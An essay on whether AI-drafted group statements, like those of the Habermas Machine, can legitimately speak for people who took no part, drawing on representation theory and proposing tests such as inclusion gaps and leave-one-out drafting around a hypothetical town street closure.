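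The experiments modestly support using AI to raise a forgotten concern. Students in two small studies considered more perspectives, and Jang and colleagues found that agents produced varied arguments even when they misrepresented the public's opinions. They too conclude that AI agents are better suited to bringing out arguments than to simulating a public. There is much less support for giving an AI representative a vote. The case is stronger when the absent person has supplied her views, as users of Habermolt do, but the best test so far relied on estimated agreement and covered only the critique.

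If a representative can speak but not vote, the group can ignore it. If a model reminded the five residents about disabled passengers and they didn't change their minds, statement A would still win, even though the carer's concern had come up.

The council could reduce this risk by treating the reminder as a reason to find a carer. A model might generate the question, "Is there anyone who could not reach the shops without a car?" This question does not attribute an opinion to anyone, and it is useful even if the model has no information about the town. It could also help the carer's brother, who could not be interviewed, by leading the council to her.

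## By what right anyone speaks for people who took no part

A council that finds the carer can ask what she thinks and what her brother needs. It cannot do this for everyone, so if it publishes a text as the town's view, it attributes opinions to people who never gave any. Elected politicians also speak for people they have never met, and political theorists have developed several accounts of what entitles a representative to do so. The theorists mostly had parliaments in mind, but their standards can also be applied to five residents and a language model.

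### Authority, resemblance and service

Most modern discussion starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who in 1967 distinguished several meanings of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, these meanings lead to different ways of assessing a representative.

Voters authorise a politician by electing her, and they hold her to account by being able to vote her out. Only the council that picked the five residents authorised them, and nobody can remove them from a group that breaks up after an afternoon. The councillors were elected, which may entitle them to close the street. It does not entitle them to report that the town agrees, because they can have the power to decide for people without knowing what those people think.

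Pitkin also distinguished standing for people from acting for them. A representative can stand for people by resembling them, as a random sample does, or by being a symbol they accept, as a monarch may be. Five residents are too few to resemble a town. Their statement might still become a symbol if enough townspeople liked it, but that would not make it more useful to the carer.

Pitkin put most weight on acting for people, which meant acting in their interest and "in a manner responsive to them". Suppose the drafting model adds an exemption for disabled passengers unprompted, and the council publishes statement B. The carer gets what she needs, but only by luck, since nobody would have noticed if she had needed something else. Pitkin required only that the wishes of the represented be "potentially there and potentially relevant", not that a representative follow instructions. A council that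 would reconsider its text if it heard from the carer therefore comes closer to representing her than one that would not, even if both publish the same words.

### Representatives one did not elect

People are sometimes best represented by someone they had no part in choosing. Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts, felt responsible for gay people in other states, who could not vote for him. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this *surrogate representation*, which she defines as representation by someone "with whom one has no electoral relationship" (quoted in Lavi, *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective*).

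A councillor from another ward, whose son uses a wheelchair, might be a surrogate of this kind for the carer. The carer could not vote the councillor out, and Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, accepts that surrogates fail the usual tests of democratic accountability. Mansbridge proposes judging the whole system of representation, including the quality of its deliberation, instead of each voter's relationship with each politician. A large parliament does fairly well by this standard. If 2 percent of people regularly drive a disabled relative and a parliament of 650 mirrors the population, about 13 members will do so too. A group of five will usually have none, so the carer would need a member without that experience to take up her cause.

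Mansbridge also describes a kind of accountability that does not depend on punishment. A representative can explain her reasons and answer questions about them, so that people can see whether she still wants what they want. The council could offer this to absent people by publishing its reasons for choosing statement A and answering anyone who phones to ask about them.

Shared experience can help a surrogate, though not always. Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* answers its title question with a contingent "yes". The case for such a surrogate is stronger where a group has reason to distrust outsiders, or where its members have not yet worked out what they want on a new issue. Suppose the shopkeeper suggests that the pharmacy could deliver medicines to people who cannot reach it. The other four might think this solves the problem, but someone who looks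 after a disabled relative might see at once that it doesn't, because the pharmacist has to see the patient.

But people with the same label can need different things, as disabled people did in York. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Wendy Salkin's argument that an outsider may be the right spokesperson when speaking would burden the group's members too much. That could apply to a carer with no free evenings. If she asked the student to make her case, he would have a better claim to speak for her than a carer she had never met.

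### A claim that its subjects can reject

The political theorist Michael Saward thinks Pitkin paid too little attention to how representatives portray the people they speak for. *The Representative Claim* (Saward 2006) treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and that others may accept or reject. Saward separates five parts of such a claim. In the main street case, the maker is the council and the subject is the group statement. The statement stands for the object, a town content with daytime closure, which is only a picture of the referent, the people who actually live there. The audience is councillors and local readers.

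Fossen, who builds on Saward's account, distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something. A solicitor acts for a client, while a cartoonist might portray a prime minister as a lion. When the council publishes statement A as the town's view, it portrays the carer as accepting the closure, though nobody has acted for her.

Saward stresses that people can always dispute how others portray them by asking, in his words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim can silence people by replacing their voices, but it can also give them something to contest. If the statement said that disabled residents could manage with early deliveries, the carer would probably be angry, and she would have an obvious sentence to dispute. Statement A never mentions disabled people, so she might read it without realising that it affects her.

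It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. The council's main audience may be its own transport committee, which could accept the statement even if no townspeople had seen it. Salkin argues that audiences can make someone an informal representative by treating her as one, even if she does not know about the role or want it. This could happen to the five residents. The father wrote a paragraph about his children's walk to school, and he may be surprised to learn that officials now quote it as the view of local parents.

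Saward's account describes how such claims work, but Hayat (2019) points out in *Representation as Proposition* that it gives no test of whether a claim is democratic. Hayat contrasts two ways of creating a group by speaking for it. A spokesperson can impose an identity on people, which the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called "usurpatory ventriloquism", or propose one they can judge and refuse. Hayat suggests inclusiveness as the democratic standard. By this reasoning, the council's statement can be a proposal to the carer only if she hears about it while she can still change it.

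### Representing arguments instead of people

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in 2008 that an assembly could represent *discourses*, or shared ways of understanding an issue, instead of particular people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had in mind international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose decisions affect too many people for all of them to take part. Dryzek and Niemeyer imagined a chamber with a speaker for each important discourse. Researchers could identify the discourses by asking people to sort a set of statements by how strongly they agreed with each one, then looking for common patterns.

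The proposal suits language models better than most theories of representation do, because a model can often list the familiar positions in a dispute without data on who holds them. In the main street dispute, these would probably include safety, trade, public space, and access for people who cannot walk far. Disability campaigners have made the access argument for years, so an organiser who checked the five paragraphs against such a list would see that it was missing, without having to find the carer first.

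A discourse contains general reasons, though, and the carer's problem depends on particular facts. Two people who both care about access might disagree over whether to exempt cars or run a shuttle bus from the car park. If the model states the case for access badly, a supporter has to notice the error. A list of discourses also does not show how many people hold each one, so the council could publish it as an account of the main positions but would have no grounds for calling any of them the town's view.

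### Asking everyone else to defer

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects that giving decisions to a small assembly would require everyone else to defer blindly. Deference is blind when people have to accept a decision without being able to judge the reasons for it or control those who made it. Voters also defer to politicians, but not blindly, because they can vote them out of office.

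Supporters of assemblies, including Fishkin, answer that a random sample shows what the rest of the public would have concluded if it had taken part. Lafont replies that members are supposed to change their minds as they learn, and that once they do, they no longer mirror a public that hasn't. Assemblies also tend to divide. If 60 of 100 members end up favouring a plan, an outsider who opposes it cannot tell whether she would have joined the 60 or the 40.

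The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a more modest kind of trust. Nobody can study every public question, so people have to rely on someone else's judgement. Ordinary citizens with no political careers to protect may deserve more trust than parties or lobbyists. People need not trust the assembly blindly if they can see how it worked and look more closely when they have doubts.

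In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in the Canadian province of British Columbia spent most of the year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. The province put the recommendation to a referendum in 2005, where it won 57.7 percent of the vote, short of the 60 percent it needed. Voters could use the assembly's work as advice and still reject its recommendation. Lafont accepts assemblies that inform public debate in this way, so she and their defenders disagree mainly about who should have the final say.

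A statement drafted from five opinions has a weaker claim to speak for people who took no part than such an assembly does, in nearly every respect. The carer would have to trust the software as well as five people who were not randomly selected and who may have spent fifteen minutes on the subject without speaking to one another.

One advantage of the statement is that the council can easily reopen it. Reconvening 160 people whenever someone objects would be impractical, but a drafting system could take in the carer's paragraph and produce new candidate statements within minutes. This helps only if the council treats the text as a draft. Once the council treats it as the town's decision, Lafont's objection applies more strongly than it does to an assembly.

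### Those who can never object

Some of the people affected will never read the statement. The carer's brother cannot understand it. If the closure involves new paving and a wider road through the next village, many of the people who will live with the result have not been born yet. The diverted traffic might also kill toads that cross the village road each spring to breed.

Goodin suggested a partial remedy in his 2000 essay *Democratic Deliberation Within*. He argued that because no conversation can include everyone in a large society, people should do some of their deliberating privately, by imagining how matters look to those who are absent. Novels, films and conversations with others can make this easier. Goodin meant the practice to improve public discussion, and he thought it could extend to future generations and others who cannot speak for themselves.

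The council could easily try this idea by asking the five residents, before they write or rank anything, to imagine getting to the pharmacy with someone who can walk only a few steps. That might raise their ratings of statement B enough for it to win. The residents' own ratings would then reflect some concern for the brother, so nobody would have to invent a vote for him.

However, people can misjudge what others' lives are like. Iris Marion Young gave the example of a telephone survey, used by the state of Oregon in planning its health care, that asked people to imagine living with various disabilities. Many said they would rather be dead than blind or in a wheelchair. Disabled people objected that they generally found their own lives well worth living. Young concluded that people who imagine themselves in someone else's position often bring their own fears to it, so they also need to listen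 to others. Habermas had a similar reason for insisting on real discussion. Neither argument helps the brother much, though the residents could at least listen to people who know him.

The main alternative is a trustee, someone with a duty to look after another's interests using her own judgement. The idea owes much to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke saw interests as objective and not attached to particular people. If that is right, a trustee could discover the interests of the unborn or of toads without needing their opinions. Saward mentions related modern proposals by Goodin, Andrew Dobson and Robyn Eckersley to extend representation to future generations and the natural world, including by giving them proxy representatives.

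A few governments have appointed trustees of this kind. Since 2017, New Zealand law has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person, and two people speak for it, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with ties to the river. Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations in 2001 but did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. The post depended entirely on support from the politicians of the day, since people not yet born could not defend it.

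It is also hard to tell whether a trustee is doing the job well. Saward objects that the usual idea of a trustee takes the interests of the represented as given, when in practice someone has to interpret them. This is a bigger problem for some absentees than for others. A trustee for toads can fairly safely assume that they are better off not being run over. But trustees for future residents could disagree, and no future resident can tell the council which of them is right. One might want the street closed for the sake of the climate, while another might want it kept open because nobody knows how people will travel in fifty years.

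A trustee may also have interests of her own. The carer is probably the best person to speak for her brother, but she would benefit from being able to park outside the pharmacy, and he might enjoy a quiet street more than she realises. The council should first check whether he can express a preference in some other way, because organisers have often been too quick to assume that disabled people cannot contribute. It could also ask a second person who knows him, such as a nurse.

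For people who cannot object yet, keeping the decision reversible may matter more than finding the right spokesperson. Future residents can remove a row of bollards much more easily than they can rebuild a demolished car park.

### Critics and defenders of AI mediation

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly worry about its effect on participants, but some of their objections also concern people outside the group. Palomo Hernández argues that a small group needs a connection to the wider public, which organisations such as associations and parties usually provide. The machine does not include these organisations at any stage. He also objects that it treats its agreement as final, whereas Habermas holds that any political decision may be mistaken and must stay open to challenge.

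The second objection applies less to the software than to the people using it. Nothing in the software would stop a council from inviting objections. Tessler and colleagues describe their aim as a statement that "the discussants would collectively endorse", which implies nothing about whether anyone else would endorse it. The lack of a connection to the wider public is harder to address, because someone has to take the draft to the carers' group, the pharmacy and the next village, and bring back what people there think of it.

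Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, describe what can happen when technology replaces that work. In 2023 the European Commission held a citizens' panel on learning mobility, which includes studying abroad. The organisers used an image generator to create portraits of imaginary people whom the policy was meant to help. Several were women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this kind of technical fix a "shortcut", a word they take from Lafont, and would rather strengthen unions, social movements and other organisations through which people can act together.

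Disabled people in York regained their parking after an organised campaign, which offers some support for this view. But organisations leave people out too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research showing that representatives who come from a disadvantaged group can betray its worst-off members. A carers' association may consist mainly of carers who have time for meetings, and so leave out the carer on the main street.

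Lazar and Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that language models should be kept out of formal decisions because the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. An ordinary vote gives them one, since they can see how the count went. If a language model writes the options and predicts people's preferences, nobody can fully inspect or repeat what it did, so the losers can reasonably suspect bias or tampering, especially when the stakes are high.

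This is a strong objection to letting a machine settle a dispute, but it applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Its rule for counting ballots is public, and participants rank the finalists themselves, though the drafting and the predicted ballots remain opaque. Transparency also helps absent people less than it helps participants who lost. If the five residents chose statement A in an open vote, the carer could follow every step of the count and see that it didn't include her, but she would still have no reason to accept the result as hers.

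Lazar and Manuali are less hostile to using language models to summarize public comments, provided the summaries are good enough. They warn that models tend to pick up common points and miss unusual ones, such as a few people's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. Human officials also miss things, but they can be held responsible for their mistakes, and their individual biases may partly cancel out. If a single model read every consultation, it could make the same mistake in all of them.

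They concede that politicians often represent people poorly and that AI representatives might one day follow a person's preferences more faithfully. They worry more that people would no longer change their minds by meeting those they disagree with. If a program puts the carer's case, the father can weigh the argument without meeting the neighbour whose life the closure would make harder. Pressly, in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, considers the related question of what citizens may lose and gain when machines become their partners in democratic discussion. But if someone cannot attend, the alternative to a program may be that nobody raises her case.

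Tessler and colleagues defend AI mediation mainly by how it treats participants, as in their tests of minority influence and their case for including far larger groups. This answers the objection that the AI simply favours the majority of participants. It does not give an organiser any right to speak for people who took no part, and they do not claim that it does.

### What the wording can honestly claim

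The council can avoid much of the difficulty by claiming less. Each of the following openings would need different support.

| Opening | What the council would need |
|---|---|
| "We, the five residents who wrote, agree that …" | Confirmation from all five that they accept the final text |
| "Most of the residents we asked agree that …" | Their answers to the final text, and an account of how it chose them |
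| "Most people in the town probably agree that …" | Answers from a large random sample in which few people refused to take part |
| "The council has decided that …" | Legal authority and a proper decision |
| "The town believes that …" | Evidence of near-unanimity, which it is unlikely ever to have |

The first opening may sound weak, but the council can still use the text as advice. The fourth is honest in a different way, because it places responsibility on people whom voters can remove. It is misleading for the council to use five people's agreement to make its own decision look like everybody's.

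Disclosing who made the text also matters. An article for the Political Studies Association argues that a representative claim is better the more it reveals about its maker's intentions and worldview. For the main street, the disclosure would include who chose the question, who picked the residents and which parts came from the model alone. These details may be especially important for AI-written texts. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post by the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra for Communications of the ACM, warns that people who regard a machine's statement as neutral may be less inclined to question it.

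The council should also list who is missing. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that representation always makes some people present and others absent, and she distinguishes between being missing from the room and being silent in it. The council's list could make the same distinction, saying for example that nobody who depends on a car to reach the shops took part, that nobody from outside the town was eligible, and that the five who did take part never discussed disabled access. This is more informative than a table of ages and postcodes. The list will still omit anyone the council has not thought of, so it should end with an invitation to point out who else is missing.

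That invitation needs a period for objections before the council relies on the text. English and Welsh councils already have to publish a notice and accept objections for at least 21 days before making a permanent traffic order. The group statement should have its own period, because officials may already be quoting it as proof of public support by the time the council proposes an order.

The council cannot treat silence during this period as consent. The carer might never see a notice on the council's website, so the council should also put one up in the pharmacy and accept objections by phone. It should not judge objections by their number. If 2 percent of the adults in a town of 20,000 adults regularly drove a disabled relative, there would be 400 of them. If one in a hundred of those drivers objected, the council would receive four objections, and a single one could reveal the problem.

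An objection also has to be able to change something. The council could run the drafting process again with the carer's paragraph included and let her rank the results. If the council still preferred statement A, it could print her objection beside the text so that readers would know the "we" didn't include her. If the council later ignored her objection, she would have a written record of it, as the residents of West Dulwich did when they went to court.

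## Tests that would reveal when absent people are badly served

A period for objections helps only if absent people notice the statement in time. Organisers could find problems sooner by testing a draft on people who had no part in it, but most evaluations check only how well a text serves the people whose views it used. Enríquez and colleagues say that good summarising needs "attention to what is excluded as much as what is included". Yet most of the measures they suggest for judging such systems are about participants, including their gains in knowledge and changes of opinion.

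### What DeliberationBank measures

DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, comes close to testing how well summaries serve absent people. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five language models summarised batches of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote their own opinion and rated one of the 750 summaries on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

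These judges' views had not gone into the summaries, so their ratings show how outsiders react to a summary. But the researchers used the ratings mainly to train a small model that estimates how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then compared 18 language models by having the small model score each summary only against the opinions that had gone into it. A language model could therefore do well on this benchmark even if outsiders disliked its summaries. The human ratings can't be used to measure an inclusion gap either, because the people who wrote the original 3,000 opinions never rated the summaries.

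The researchers could make the missing comparison without recruiting anyone. When a model summarises 50 of the 300 opinions on a question, the trained judge could score the summary against the other 250 opinions as well as those 50. The difference between the two average scores would be a predicted inclusion gap. This estimate would include the judge's errors and cover only people similar to the original 300.

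The benchmark does reveal a problem for minorities who were heard. The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries' scores for reflecting a person's view were up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who said yes. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Because of how the researchers rescaled the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is equivalent to 0.64 of a point on the five-point scale that the human judges used. However, these scores came from the trained judge, and nobody asked the people in the minority how well the summaries reflected their views.

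The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions and found an average gap of about 0.036 across all ten questions. When they picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was about 0.001. Other tests should include this comparison with random picks, because it shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

Few people were both flagged by the software as unusual and aware of holding a minority view. For example, the software flagged one person who used AI to help brew kombucha, but that person did not think of this as a minority view. Organisers therefore cannot find everyone with an unusual situation by asking people whether they are in a minority.

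### Why a model cannot do the judging

Asking a language model how absent people would rate a statement is much easier than finding them, but the model's answers may be inaccurate. In DeliberationBank, ordinary models' ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4 when both received the same instructions. A model trained to judge statements reached about 0.48 on average, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. On two questions outside its training data, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. It might do as poorly on a dispute about one town's main street, which would also be new to it.

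Some of the mismatch is probably noise in the human ratings, and newer models may do better than these 2025 models. But an organiser would have to collect real ratings from the missing group to confirm that.

Model judges can also give contradictory results. Low and colleagues had two models compare statements from several drafting methods with a baseline statement, on behalf of each AI representative in ten deliberations. One method simply told a language model to be specific. One judge rated its statements as representing people better than the baseline in 26 percent of the clear-cut comparisons, and the other did in 87 percent.

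Telling an AI judge to answer as a carer may not help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive messages were with ratings from 971 people. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. When a model was given a demographic profile, its ratings tended to move towards those of majority groups but away from those of minority groups. The study did not cover disability or support for policies, so the effect of a carer's profile is unknown.

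A simulated panel also hides the problem of people who don't respond. In the group discussions Shao recreated, about a fifth of the human participants never posted, while the AI agents almost always posted. Models may still help weed out poor drafts early on, but the tests below all need human raters.

### How to read the inclusion gap

For a statement *s*, the inclusion gap is

gap(s) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ(s) − (1/m) Σ aⱼ(s)

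The first sum runs over the *n* people whose views the drafting system received, and the second over *m* people whose views it did not. Each *a* is one person's agreement with the statement, here on a seven-point scale. To examine one missing group, the organisers include only its members in the second sum.

In the earlier example, the five residents rate statement A, which closes the main street without an exemption, at 5.4 on average. If carers in general rate it at 2, as the carer does, the gap is 3.4. For statement B, which lets cars carrying disabled passengers through, the residents' average is 5.0 and the carers' is 6, so the gap is −1.0. Choosing B over A lowers the residents' average by 0.4 points and raises the carers' by 4, so a negative gap is not necessarily a fault.

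A small gap is harder to interpret, because very different statements can produce one.

| Participants' average | Missing group's average | How specific is the text? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Specific | It suits both |
| 5 | 5 | Vague | People may be agreeing to different things |
| 3 | 3 | Specific | It suits neither |
| 6 | 3 | Specific | It suits participants but not the missing group |

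The organisers should publish both averages and the share of people on each side who disagree. An average of 5 might mean that everybody mildly agrees, or that three quarters of the group rate the text at 6 and the rest at 2.

They also need a measure of how specific the text is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how much readers disagree about what a text allows. Each reader considers a list of concrete cases and says whether the text permits each one and whether it prohibits it. The researchers combine the two answers into a number from 0 (not allowed) to 1 (allowed). If the average across readers is *x*, the ambiguity for that case is

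4x(1 − x)

This is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they are evenly split. The text's overall score is the average across cases.

One case for the main street could be a car bringing a disabled passenger to the pharmacy at noon. Readers of "The main street should be safe and welcoming for everyone" might split evenly over whether it allows the car, which gives a score of 1. If 95 percent of readers think statement A forbids the car and 95 percent think statement B allows it, both statements score 0.19. They are equally specific, but only B works for the carer, so a specificity score cannot replace her rating.

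Human readers should do this test too. When Dong and colleagues created a set of policies that sounded clearer or vaguer than they were, models that rated ambiguity directly ranked the policies in almost the reverse of the correct order. Having models play many different readers worked better, but in a test on 20 university speech policies, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with real readers' scores.

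People who run these exercises often suspect that vague wording attracts agreement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that agreement is usually easier to find on bland or abstract statements. The scoring guide that Ravi and colleagues used warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality.

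Dong and colleagues found little sign of this. In four Polis discussions, vaguer statements did not have broader support across opinion groups. The Habermas Machine's vaguer statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or slightly favourable ones, while disagreement hardly changed. The evidence is tentative, since simulated readers supplied the ambiguity scores and all the agreement ratings came from participants. But it suggests another way vague wording could narrow the gap between participants and absent people without helping anyone. If it lowers participants' average rating from 6 to 5 and leaves absent people's at 4, the gap falls from 2 to 1.

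Flechtner makes a related criticism of how researchers evaluated the Habermas Machine, arguing that participants' high rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording they could all accept.

### Leaving out one person

The easiest test is to repeat the drafting with one participant's opinion removed, much as Bakker and colleagues did. For the main street, the system would write one statement from all five residents' paragraphs and five more that each omit a different resident's paragraph. The residents would rate all six without knowing which was which. Each person's loss is her rating of the full statement minus her rating of the one written without her paragraph. The test takes 30 ratings and no new recruits, though the council should tell the residents afterwards what it hid from them.

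A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so some of each loss will be due to chance. The council can estimate how much by drafting several statements, each from all five paragraphs, and comparing their ratings.

If the shopkeeper's loss is large, the system depends heavily on each person's input, and people outside the room are probably at risk too. A small loss is less informative, because the café owner may have made the same points as the shopkeeper. The test also cannot detect a concern that none of the five has, so the carer's problem would not show up.

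### Leaving out a whole group

A stronger test removes everyone who shares a particular situation. Suppose researchers recruit 100 townspeople, 20 of whom regularly drive a disabled relative. The system drafts one statement from all 100 opinions and another from the 80 that remain without the carers'. It has to ignore the 20 carers at every step, including the predicted ballots, the real rankings and the critiques, or their influence will creep back in. All 100 people then rate both statements, and the measure is

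group's loss = its average rating of the draft that used its views − its average rating of the draft that did not

If the two drafts turned out like statements B and A, the carers' loss would be 4 points. The researchers should also report how the other 80 people's ratings changed, since including the carers could lower them.

Carers may dislike any plan to close the street, which would produce an inclusion gap even if the system had served them as well as it could. Comparing the same carers' ratings of two drafts removes most of that effect.

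The researchers need a third draft that leaves out 20 other people at random, because drawing on fewer opinions may itself make a statement worse. In DeliberationBank, average scores rose as the number of opinions in a summary grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. If the 20 people left out at random lose 0.3 points and the carers lose 4, the carers' loss is mostly due to who they are and what only they would have said.

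The main weakness of the test is that it needs members of the missing group to take part. The 20 carers would need enough free time to write an opinion and rate several statements, so they may know less about the worst difficulties than a carer who can never leave the house. The test also evaluates the drafting system more than any particular text, so a good result would not justify a council using the system with five people and publishing the output unchecked.

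### Showing the draft to a fresh panel

To check a statement before publishing it, the council has to show it to outsiders. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* reports such a test for three sets of guidelines for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines and wars. About 1,000 new people voted on each set. Support ranged from 75 to 81 percent overall and was at least 70 percent in every group reported. Each project, including the earlier rounds, took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

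The reported groups covered age, gender, religion, race, education and party, but not disability. Carers would barely affect the total in a general panel, so the council should recruit a separate panel of them, perhaps with help from the pharmacy, local doctors and a carers' association. These carers would rate the final text and say whether its "we" could fairly include them. The inclusion gap for carers is the difference between their average rating and the participants' average.

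In the three votes, support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 percent, so ratings of each sentence can reveal objections that don't show in the overall figure. Support for a whole policy rose every time after people had gone through its clauses one by one. The carers should therefore give their overall rating first, or the council should at least report whether it asked for that rating before or after the clauses.

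A carer may not realise at first that statement A applies to her own car. After the first rating, the council could ask people, "Could you still do everything you now do on the main street?" and then invite them to rate the text again.

The council could also tell a random half of the panel that no carers had taken part in the drafting. If that half rates the same text lower than the other half does, part of the objection is to being left out, and better wording will not remove that part.

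A fresh panel still contains only people the organisers can reach. The three American panels came from an online recruitment service, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is limited to people who are online and comfortable with technology. Carers who respond to a notice in a pharmacy may be unusually angry about the closure or unusually well organised. Phone calls and home visits would help but would make the test slower and more expensive.

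### Swapping the missing group

Some groups give lower ratings than others whatever they read. To separate that habit from the effect of being left out, researchers can change which group is missing. In a made-up example, carers rate everything one point lower than parents do. The researchers write one draft without the carers' opinions and another without the parents', then ask both groups to rate both drafts.

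| | Carers' average | Parents' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without the carers' views | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Draft without the parents' views | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each group rates the draft that left it out one point lower than the other draft. Either row alone would misstate the effect of being left out, because the gap is two points in the first row and zero in the second. The average of these two gaps gives the correct answer of 1.

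With more groups, the test can also show whether the system represents some absent groups better than others. A model's training text probably contains a lot about parents who worry about traffic, so the model may include their concerns even if no parent writes a paragraph. It may do less well for people who care for a disabled brother. For a fair comparison, researchers should remove the same number of people from each group.

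Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If none of ten groups loses anything by being left out, and researchers test each at the usual 5 percent level, they still have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent loss. A stricter threshold solves this but requires more raters. Groups also overlap. Some carers may be parents, so leaving out all the parents would also remove those carers' views.

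### Comparing concerns

Ratings show that a group is unhappy with a draft but not what is missing from it. For that, organisers can ask members of the group what the decision would change for them and then look for those concerns in the text. They should do this before anyone in the group sees the draft, because people who have just read a paragraph about delivery hours will tend to talk about delivery hours. The basic measure is

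coverage = concerns the draft deals with ÷ concerns the group raised

The list has to come from people, because language models missed most of the points that commenters made in the DOCKET study.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises pairing coverage with validity, which means checking whether people actually support the views in a text or think them defensible. A model scored on coverage alone could get full marks by listing every objection it could generate.

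Counting the concerns a draft addresses can mislead. Suppose ten carers raise four concerns between them. Nine need to stop within a few steps of the pharmacy, four are worried about the hours, three want somewhere warm to wait, and two want a place to turn the car round. A draft that addresses everything except the first concern covers 75 percent of the concerns but fails nine of the ten carers. The council should therefore ask each person which concern would decide whether she could accept the statement, and report for how many people the draft resolves that concern.

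Somebody also has to judge whether a sentence in the draft addresses a concern. If the council records the need to stop near the pharmacy as "accessibility", a promise to "take accessibility into account" would seem to address that need.

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, show how much this sorting depends on who does it. They gave four language models 1,260 public comments on which foods American shops must stock to accept government food benefits. The models were 93 to 96 percent accurate at telling supporters from opponents, but one model sorted the comments into 137 themes on average and another into 237. The models agreed more when the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories written by experts, but the researchers thought the list had only suppressed the differences. A human reader reread 40 of the comments after seeing the models' labels, and often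 framed a comment in a way that none of the models had suggested. This was only one reader, but the result is a good reason to let the carers decide whether the draft meets their concerns.

Automation could help with larger numbers of interviews. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that groups the opinions in crowd discussions and then uses a model to judge which of those opinions a text expresses. A council could handle hundreds of interviews in a similar way, as long as people checked the model's judgments about unfamiliar situations.

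The council can use the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, to help decide when to stop interviewing. The chance that the next concern mentioned will be new is roughly the number of concerns mentioned exactly once, divided by the total number of mentions. If 40 interviews produce 60 mentions and 12 of the concerns came up only once, the chance is about 12/60, or 20 percent, so the council should keep going. The estimate applies only to people like those already interviewed. For example, if all 40 are carers who own cars, they might never mention the bus, and the estimate would not show that concerns about it were missing.

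### How many people to ask

The number of raters depends mainly on the size of the gap that the organisers want to be able to detect. For two separate sets of people, the number needed on each side is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / g²

Here *g* is the gap and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if there is no gap, the test will wrongly detect a gap 5 percent of the time. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning it will detect a real gap of size *g* 80 percent of the time. The table assumes that σ is 1.5 on a seven-point scale.

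| Gap to detect | Raters needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 880 |
| 0.47 | About 160 |
| 1 | About 36 |
| 2 | About 10 |

The second row uses the gap that Bakker and colleagues measured. The lower end of their confidence interval was 0.21, and detecting a gap that small would take about 800 people on each side. If opinions were more divided, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 1.5, detecting a gap of 0.47 would take about 280 people on each side.

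Panels this large are hard to recruit from small groups. If 400 of the town's 20,000 adults are carers, as in the earlier example, a panel of 160 would need two in every five of them. The council would have to contact about 8,000 residents at random to find that many. But the carers' gap for statement A is 3.4 points, which would almost certainly show up with only ten carers. A council with little money can therefore use a small panel to look for serious harm, as long as it doesn't take an unclear result as proof that there is no gap.

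The main-street group has only five participants, so the council can never get ratings from 160 of them. This need not matter if the council only wants to know about one statement, because the five ratings are then a complete record of what the participants think, and about 80 outsiders are enough to detect a gap of 0.47. To learn whether a drafting system generally favours participants, researchers would have to combine results from many groups. They could not treat all the ratings as independent, because people who rate the same statement are reacting to the same strengths and faults.

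A test needs fewer raters if the same people rate both drafts. If carers' ratings of the two drafts have a correlation of 0.5, a test with about 80 carers could detect an average loss of 0.47.

### What the tests cannot reach

Somebody has to think of a group before researchers can leave it out, recruit a panel from it or ask about its concerns. The council might test for carers, parents, shopkeepers and cyclists but never consider the night-shift nurse who is awake to collect her prescription only at noon. Leaving out one person at a time doesn't require a list of groups, but it covers only people who are already taking part. A random panel of townspeople doesn't require a list either, but its average can hide a small group's responses. The software that DeliberationBank's researchers used to find unusual opinions can find only opinions that someone has submitted.

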